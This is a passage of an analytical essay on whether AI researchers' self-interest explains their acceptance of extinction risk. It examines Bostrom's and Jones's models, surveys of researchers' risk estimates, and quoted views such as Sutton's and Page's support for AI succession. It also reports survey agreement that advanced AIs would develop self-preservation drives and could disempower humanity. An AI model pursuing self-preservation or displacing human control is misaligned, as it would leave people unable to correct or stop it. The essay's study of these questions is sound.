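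The waits get shorter when safety research is very fast, because the job is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

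Bostrom sets *m*₀, the constant death rate, at one in 40, or 2.5% a year, so that people live an average of 40 more years. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the people alive. Because real death rates start low and climb with age, the model overstates how deadly a short delay is by a factor of about three. With 0.8% in the formula, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, and a world facing a 20% risk should wait several years instead of eight months.

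For a 35-year-old, the same formula gives about 2%. This makes it hard to explain the field's hurry by its members' hopes of living longer. Those hopes are a good selfish reason to want superintelligence within one's lifetime, but for young people they are a poor reason to want it this year, unless the risk is already very low or safety research is making no progress.

Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ in this way, and that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from speed. He expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents', and he leaves future generations for other work. He says that nobody controls the date, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular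 policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and disown it when challenged. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. Someone who wants humanity to continue after her death, for example, has a preference that no number of extra years for her can satisfy. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent either, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf.

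Häggström is 58, so under the model he should be more eager to launch than most AI researchers. He writes that he worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65.

The charge of deniability seems a little harsh, because Bostrom states the restriction in the title and again at the start. But he also disclaims policy advice and then closes with a slogan about moving quickly, which gives some grounds for the charge. The objection about consent is a good one against using the model to decide what the world should do. It has less force here, where the model only has to describe what a selfish person would want, whether or not others consent. The objection about preferences does matter here, because the calculation doesn't apply to researchers who care whether humanity outlives them.

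### Money buys less risk than years do

People who make the self-interest argument usually mention money before longevity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, and each of those years carries a 1% risk of extinction. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should switch off the AI when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

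How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 1, people run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after accepting about a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they never switch it on, because the ratio of growth to risk is then 5 and life is already worth 6. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the totals.

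In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and no more than 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years don't lose their value as extra money does.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They find that this preference reverses only if people's satisfaction from consumption has no upper limit, and that even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

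Jones points out that rich people should be much less willing than poor ones to take such gambles, which counts against the idea that AI executives gamble for money. With γ at 2, a person's satisfaction in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption as a multiple of the American average. Someone at the average would accept up to a 7.7% risk of death to double her consumption for the rest of her life. Someone who already consumes ten times the average would accept up to 0.7%, and someone who consumes a hundred times the average would accept up to 0.07%.

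### When the selfish answer changes

The ordinary employee in these examples keeps working because her influence is negligible, but the head of a leading laboratory can affect the risk. Suppose a chief executive thinks that launching a system carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that if the company held back there would be a 25% chance that nobody else launched anything as dangerous. Holding back would then reduce the risk of extinction, and so of the executive's own death, by five percentage points. For someone who already consumes a hundred times the average, doubling that consumption is worth only a 0.07% risk of death, so a selfish executive who wanted money and believed these numbers would hold back.

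High risk and large influence together therefore reverse the answer, but either one alone may not. A junior engineer who puts the risk at 50% still gains almost nothing by resigning, and an executive who puts it at one in a million has little to fear.

So greed explains why employees stay better than it explains why their bosses do, at least when the bosses admit to a large risk. An executive who carries on may think that a rival would launch anyway, or that the company's presence makes things safer. Some may want glory or influence, which Bostrom mentions as reasons why particular people might want superintelligence sooner than would be best for their health and comfort. These models leave both out.

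Even the employee has selfish reasons to want everyone to stop. Suppose that 100,000 researchers each add one in ten million to the risk, so that together they add one percentage point, and that each would give up $50,000 by stopping. A researcher who stops alone gets a reduction in risk worth $1 to her. If a rule makes all of them stop, she gives up the same $50,000 but gets a reduction worth $100,000. She can sensibly keep working and still vote for the rule, so the support that some laboratory employees have given to a coordinated slowdown needn't be hypocritical or especially altruistic.

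Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation for a whole country. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones then allows for spending on safety not working very well. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is still worth spending at least 1% of national income on safety every year, even without placing any value on future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

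The researcher's vote depends on how much she would lose. If stopping would cost her $1 million instead of $50,000, her loss would exceed the $100,000 benefit and she will oppose the rule. Other people could afford to change her vote by compensating her. Paying all 100,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person alive.

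## Finding out what AI researchers believe about the risk

People use the self-interest argument to explain why AI researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, so it matters how many of them are unconcerned. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, whose results look contradictory. In one, the typical researcher gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity or permanently disempowering it. In another, only 3% of researchers call this their greatest worry.

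### The probabilities researchers give

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey still described the 2024 results as coming soon, so the latest published answers date from October 2023, a long time ago in this field. At the time, respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

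For the 2023 survey, Grace and her coauthors emailed everyone they could find who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Nearly all of them answered the old question about how machines that outperform people at everything would affect humanity. Each respondent was also meant to get one of three new questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

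| Question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outperform people at everything turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

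The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave large numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe overall. Yet the question about losing control got the highest answers. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently matters a good deal. The 5% is therefore best read as only "small but not negligible".

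Even so, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Self-interest might still have lowered researchers' estimates, say from 20% to 5%, but it hasn't led most respondents to believe there is no risk.

The puzzle from 2016 was also still there in 2023. That year, 54% of respondents said Stuart Russell's problem, that machines may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. But respondents still didn't generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

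Grace's team also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Someone who fears the technology, and builds it only because rivals would build it anyway, should prefer slower progress. Going by these answers, that describes at most about a third of the field.

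### The worries researchers put first

The 3% figure comes from a University College London survey conducted in June and July 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words.

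The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, the main coder, describes the work and gives the full results. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

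These rankings depend partly on how finely the team divided the subject, but existential risk is a minority worry however the categories are drawn. Worries about aligning and controlling AI had their own category (4.0%), as did advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. But the kinds of misuse also belong together, and nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned at least one of them.

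The two surveys are compatible because AI Impacts asked for a probability and the London team asked for a priority. Someone may think there is a 5% chance that her house will burn down one day and still worry most about the mortgage. The AI Impacts respondents gave both kinds of answer. When Grace's team asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked first, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern, and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh.

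So we can't infer from the 3% that the other 97% dismiss the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative dangers. It is fair evidence against the view that the field is preoccupied with extinction, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how probable researchers think extinction is.

Together, though, the surveys make the original puzzle more striking. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would expect from misinformation or fraud. A researcher who took the 5% literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't do this, but people seldom worry in proportion to expected deaths, even if they care deeply about others.

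### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said that under this assumption, almost any result could support alarming conclusions.

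Dietterich is right that the assumption is controversial. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of his association in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But only one of the four questions about extremely bad outcomes depends on the assumption. Respondents gave answers at least as high to the other three, which are about future AI advances or advanced AI systems.

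Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich added that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. This is a serious problem for estimating the risk, but it matters less for finding out whether researchers dismiss it, since even a careless estimate of 5% isn't a dismissal if the respondent means it.

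Respondents may not mean the probabilities they give. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction in different ways. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

Grace replies that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also entered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny number. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely rounded up, but a weaker one to the idea that they had no settled estimate and took one from cues in the form.

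AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, and some critics think this may have influenced its survey questions. AI Impacts answers that such work has been easy to fund, so it would gain little by pleasing anyone, and that it spent about $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

The suspicion is another version of the self-interest argument, and it applies to the London team too. O'Donovan and colleagues think AI safety researchers have put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. Asking people for their single greatest worry suits that view about as well as asking for a probability of extinction suits AI Impacts. Readers can judge the wording of both questions for themselves, which is more useful than knowing who paid for the surveys.

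### Researchers who didn't answer

Most people invited to each survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 replies in the analysis are 4.3% of the invitations.

The AI Impacts response rate of 15% is better but still leaves a lot of room for error. About 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, only 8% of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, the field's true median would be zero.

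AI Impacts gives several reasons why the bias is probably much smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. More persuasively, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction.

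Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the survey, and suggested that junior people with less email are more likely to reply. Grace found that seniority made little difference to the answers. That comparison covers only the senior people who replied, but it's still some evidence against Mitchell's worry.

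### Changing who gets asked

Other groups give very different estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers due to attend. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest was the same as the typical AI researcher's estimate.

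Few people devote their careers to a danger they think is negligible, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Selection can therefore explain why attendees were worried just as well as it can explain why people in the AI industry are unworried, if worried people avoid working there. Attendees also disagreed about what the question meant. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

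*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted an AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard. The respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and their median answer before it began fell between 40% and 60%.

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are at the other extreme. Grace reports their estimates from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues alongside the estimates of several groups of experts.

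| Group | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same study | 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 15 general existential-risk experts in the same study | 4.75% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
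| Harvard audience | 40–60% | Adapted from the question to AI researchers |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the questions, which ask about different outcomes. Literal extinction by 2100 is a much narrower event than extinction or disempowerment at any date. "Catastrophe" can be broader still. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

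Two other surveys of ordinary researchers suggest that the 5% doesn't just reflect one year's sample. In a 2019 survey cited by Grace, researchers who had published at two of the same conferences gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey, 36% of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A majority disagreed, which is compatible with a typical estimate of a few percent.

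Working for a company seems to make little difference to researchers' answers in the large surveys. Grace found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment in both industry and academia, and Karanam found that a similar share of each group worried most about existential risk. But "industry" covers anyone with a job at a company, and very few of these people build the most capable systems.

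### Whether researchers know the arguments

Researchers may give the risk a low priority because they have never come across a good argument for taking it seriously. To test this, Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mainly from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

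Participants rated how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for Russell's point that almost any objective gives a machine reason to stay in operation. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but this understates the number, because some of the 63% had heard the name.

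People who knew less were also less worried. For example, 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

Researchers who know about instrumental convergence are less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation is only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. This is too weak to give much support to Field's suggestion that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement.

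The safety researchers may account for most of even that correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Suppose they also averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged about 1. The gap between the two groups would then create a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. The familiarity averages are guesses, but they show how a few specialists could make ignorance appear to explain the whole field's views.

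People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of participants agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation, although 63% were unfamiliar with the name of the theory that predicts this. 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a textbook name for something that most people who train neural networks do.

Some researchers hear the arguments and still disagree. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field collected common objections from 42 of the interviews, then asked the survey's participants whether they agreed.

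| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

These people may be mistaken, but most of their objections are about facts, and somebody who knew the arguments well could make them. However, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% must have agreed both with that and with the statement that the risks are overstated. Perhaps they think the risks are exaggerated but real, or perhaps it is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned.

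### Cause, effect or choice

If ignorance causes low concern, teaching people the arguments should raise their concern. Field gave each participant one of four short readings at random and compared their opinions before and after. Three of the readings warned about technology, including one by Russell on AI's objectives, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

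Random assignment makes this better evidence about causes than any correlation. But only 87 people got beyond the readings, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Spending a few minutes on an extract is also very different from learning a subject. The result therefore counts against little more than the idea that one good essay would alarm researchers.

The AI Impacts survey offers a larger comparison, though without random assignment. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. An early version of the paper also reports that 71% of the first group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the second. The 71% must be an error, because the same paper gives that group's median for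 that outcome as 5%.

Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates of the risk, or people with high estimates may think about it more. Grace and her coauthors point out that they can't separate these two explanations. Either way, respondents who had thought little about the subject still said 5%, the same as respondents as a whole, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for low probabilities. It may better explain low priority, since people seldom give top priority to a danger they have hardly thought about.

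A researcher may also have good selfish reasons to remain ignorant about the risk. If quitting would reduce her own risk by an amount worth only $1 to her, as in the earlier example of an ordinary employee, then finding out whether she ought to quit is also worth very little to her. Economists call this rational ignorance. It involves no self-deception, and it would keep her from reading the arguments whether they were good or bad.

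Motivated ignorance is less innocent than ordinary ignorance, because the researcher avoids arguments about the risk that she suspects would make her job uncomfortable. If money were the main motive, avoidance should be most common among people at the leading AI companies, who have the most to lose.

The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. Every participant at a leading company reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Academics had often given the possibility little thought. One company researcher said academics feared losing funding if they talked about it, and a PhD student said they risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

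Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many had published on the topic or were recommended by other participants, so the sample doesn't show how common such fears are. They were also discussing rapid self-improvement rather than extinction itself, and companies have commercial reasons to talk about self-improvement. Still, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the company staff among them were willing to discuss the dangers.

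If academics avoid the subject to protect their reputations, that is also a form of self-interest. But participants also attributed academic scepticism to decades of failed promises about AI and to a culture that rewards criticism. An interviewer would struggle to tell someone who ignores the subject for those reasons from someone who ignores it to avoid ridicule.

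## Finding out whether researchers want different things from effective altruists

The first premise of the self-interest argument is that AI researchers and effective altruists have different goals. Some difference is almost guaranteed, because people become effective altruists by having certain goals and AI researchers by doing a certain kind of work. Vegetarians presumably care more about animals than chefs do, but that tells us little about chefs, and a difference in goals would likewise tell us little about AI researchers.

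Some people who build AI share effective altruists' goal of reducing existential risk. One Anthropic employee has written that they work on capabilities for this reason, but see about a 25% chance that doing so is "a horrible mistake". So researchers probably want different things from effective altruists on average, but this only supports the argument if the difference is large enough to change what people do.

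### Selfish goals and rival moral views

Some of the researchers' goals are self-interested and others are not. One way to sort them is to imagine that only other people benefit. Suppose a researcher hopes AI will cure ageing, then learns that the cure will arrive a year after her death. She wants the cure for other people if she would still be nearly as keen on it, and for herself if she would lose interest.

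The desire for discovery is also ambiguous, because a mathematician who wants a theorem proved may value the knowledge or may want to be the person who finds it. Whether they are delighted or crushed when a rival proves the theorem shows which they wanted.

| Goal | Who benefits | Is it selfish? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and status | The researcher | Mostly, apart from what she spends on others |
| Discovery | The researcher, or anyone who values knowledge | Only if she has to be the discoverer |
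| A longer life | The researcher, and perhaps her family | Yes, if she wants it only for herself |
| The interests of people alive now | 8 billion people | No, it is a moral view that leaves out future generations |
| Succession by AI | The AIs | No, it is a moral view that could cost the researcher her life |

Someone who thinks only existing people matter morally might give half her income to the poorest of them. It would be strange to call her selfish, even if her view of AI also suits selfish researchers.

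### Six people who have said what they want

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, gave the best-known statement of the discovery motive in a conversation with Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Raffi Khatchadourian overheard it and reported it in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

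Hinton's remark is fairly believable because he had a more respectable answer ready and chose not to use it. But he was talking about political misuse, and he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would be 122. He also doubted that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones. He thought intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar technology, but most of the harm he had in mind lay beyond his lifetime. The remark therefore doesn't show what he would do about a danger he expected to live through, and in 2023 he left Google and began warning about such a danger.

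While demonstrating his company's latest chatbot, Elon Musk said he would like to be alive to witness advanced AI, even if it turned out badly. Fortune (2025) reports that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the thought, which sounds more like accepting that outcome than choosing it.

Larry Page and Richard Sutton have defended succession, the view that AI may rightly take over from humanity. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an account of an argument in which Page, a co-founder of Google, looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won, and accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over digital life. It also quotes Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, asking an audience to suppose that AIs kill us all and then asking if it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Sutton compares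 AIs to children and sees nothing sacred in human DNA, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The essay describes succession as "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers.

Supporters of AI succession hold their own gatherings. The Center for Genetics and Society republished a report of one held in a $30 million mansion near the Golden Gate Bridge. There, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella proposed that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a mind so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. At a later event, a former congressman said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

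A purely selfish person should hate this idea, since it may involve her own death. But people who build AI could still feel flattered to think of themselves as parents of the next stage of life.

Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, has written that he "selfishly" cares about AI arriving early enough to help him, his parents and his friends, and that he would accept a limited amount of risk for this. He puts the chance that AI turns out bad for humans overall at 15%. By the test above, only part of his motive is selfish, because he would presumably want his parents to have the medicine even if he couldn't have it himself.

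Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argues more generally that if people valued humanity's long-term survival far above their own welfare, they would save an enormous share of their income for future generations. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their children. He concludes that faster AI development is easy to justify to people alive today, unless they think extinction is quite likely.

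How much people save is a poor measure of how much they care whether humanity survives. People don't expect saving more to prevent extinction, so someone could care a great deal about preventing it and still save nothing for that purpose. Future people will also probably be richer than we are, which is a reason not to leave them money. A better test would be to ask people whether they would accept a higher risk of human extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life.

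Of these six, only Hinton and Sutton are known mainly for AI research, and they gave quite different reasons. All six are memorable because they said something startling. Researchers with more ordinary motives, such as enjoying the work, needing an income and hoping to do some good, are less likely to be quoted.

### Jasmine Sun's interviews

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed less famous researchers at the leading laboratories about their broad views on AI, off the record and for about an hour each. In June 2026 she described their answers to Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

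Many of the researchers hoped that AI would end disease, make people immortal and free them from dull jobs, and thought this was worth the risks. Many also believed that somebody would build it anyway, so they could at least make it safer and might as well get rich ("get my bag"). In a New York Times essay excerpted in *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), Sun mentions young researchers with million-dollar salaries.

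People want the money partly as protection. Sun has met many young people who joined AI laboratories because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of AI and can no longer earn a living. A friend of hers at Berkeley said about half of her group of PhD students had decided to finish early and go to the laboratories. Sun says most people don't literally believe in the underclass, but that the joke affects where they choose to work.

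This fear would make the money motive stronger than the earlier calculations suggested. In Charles Jones's model, an average American would accept up to a 7.7% risk of death to double her consumption. If she expects her consumption to fall to half the average unless she takes the gamble, the same formula puts the maximum risk she would accept at 23%.

Sun also met a few prominent people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or preferred that they didn't. One told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. She stresses that such views are much less common than the others.

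Some of what Sun heard doesn't fit the first premise well. When she asked the researchers what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea and found the prospect frightening, so they evidently do think about what will happen to other people. Sun adds that an executive who doesn't care much about AI safety might pretend to, because many of the best researchers care about it and would otherwise go elsewhere. Pretending would make little sense if those researchers wanted only money.

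Some of Sun's subjects were friends or acquaintances, and all belonged to the small world of the leading laboratories. The essay drew on more than 50 interviews, but Sun (2026) explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that these included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers. The interviews also can't show which motive decides whether a researcher stays. Someone who hopes to cure cancer, thinks AI is inevitable and likes being rich might stay for any one of these reasons alone.

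### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys reach far more people, but few ask about goals. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, describes their attitudes as not well understood. The University College London survey of 4,260 researchers came closer to asking about goals. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects on the world. Respondents were keen on government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and much less keen on military AI. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fuller report on the survey, they wanted AI to reflect human values but paid no attention to social science research.

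Some of their answers went against their employers' interests. In industry, 43% said AI companies should need explicit permission before training on anyone's text or images, almost as many as the 47% in academia. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. Only 23% chose the direct pursuit, the answer one might expect from people who love discovery. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing the responsible answer, and hardly anyone would say they wanted an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits.

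Researchers in the London survey differed most clearly from other people in their factual beliefs. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Someone with the researchers' beliefs could build AI purely out of benevolence.

None of these surveys put the same questions to both AI researchers and effective altruists, so they don't provide the comparison needed to test the first premise. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public. The effective altruism movement surveys its own members, but those surveys alone can't show how far effective altruists differ from researchers. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the typical AI researcher cares half as much about humanity as the typical effective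 altruist, a hundredth as much, or about the same.

### The objection from ordinary morality

Even a large difference in goals might not matter, because a catastrophe that killed the researchers would also kill their children, parents and friends. People can object to a 10% chance of this without caring about future generations or having a theory of how to do the most good. Most people also think it is wrong to put a neighbour's life at serious risk for their own profit, whether or not they have heard of effective altruism.

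A researcher with more influence needs less altruism for quitting to be worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that she values her own life at $10 million and would lose $1 million by quitting. The table gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk for which she should quit.

| Whose lives she counts | Quits if it lowers the risk by at least |
|---|---|
| Her own | 10 percentage points |
| Her own and those of a partner and two children, equally | 2.5 percentage points |
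| Her family's, plus each stranger's at a millionth of her own | 1 in 80,000 |
| Her family's, plus each stranger's at a thousandth of her own | 1 in 80 million |
| Everyone's equally | 1 in 80 billion |

A person who values her own life at $10 million and a stranger's at a millionth of that would pay $10 to save the stranger. This is a small amount of concern for each stranger, but across 8 billion strangers it adds up to $80 billion.

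If the researcher's decision controlled the whole 10% risk, she should stop on every row of the table except the selfish one, where she would be indifferent. Different goals therefore explain very little in this case. Someone who goes ahead anyway must want something unusual, such as succession or centuries of extra life, or must doubt that the risk is 10%.

Goals matter much more when an employee has little influence. The employee in the earlier example would save 800 lives on average by quitting, at a cost to her of $1,250 each. Charities that distribute malaria nets or medicines can save a child's life for roughly $5,000. So anyone willing to donate at that price should also be willing to quit, if she trusts the numbers and is confident that her replacement wouldn't make things worse.

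Most people with money to spare give little or nothing at that price. Americans donate about 2% of their national income to charity, and little of that goes abroad. About ten thousand people, many of them effective altruists, have pledged to give at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their lives. This suggests that effective altruists are the unusual group, and that a researcher who keeps her job may be no more selfish than most people.

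The table is based on the assumption that concern for strangers grows in proportion to their number, but for most people it doesn't. Someone who would pay $10 to save one stranger usually won't pay $10 million to save a million. She may care about any particular stranger as much as an effective altruist does, but not multiply that concern by the number of strangers. Yudkowsky makes the related observation, in a passage quoted in the supplement, that people who would never hurt a child can discuss human extinction calmly.

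The gap also widens when the catastrophe is further away. A researcher of 60 who expects one in fifty years has almost no personal stake in it. If she has children, they may still be alive then, which gives her some reason to object. Someone who counts everyone equally has nearly as much reason to object as if the catastrophe were due next year. Very small risks also widen the gap, since a one-in-a-million chance of extinction matters little to one family but still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

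Concern for one's family can also be a reason to want AI sooner. Sevilla has said that it might make a big difference to his older relatives whether AI transforms the economy in ten years or in twenty. If the risk is low enough, someone who cares about his parents may want AI sooner than someone planning for all of humanity would. But if the risk is 10%, he has to weigh his parents' extra years against that chance of losing everyone he loves, including them.

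### Effective altruists have careers too

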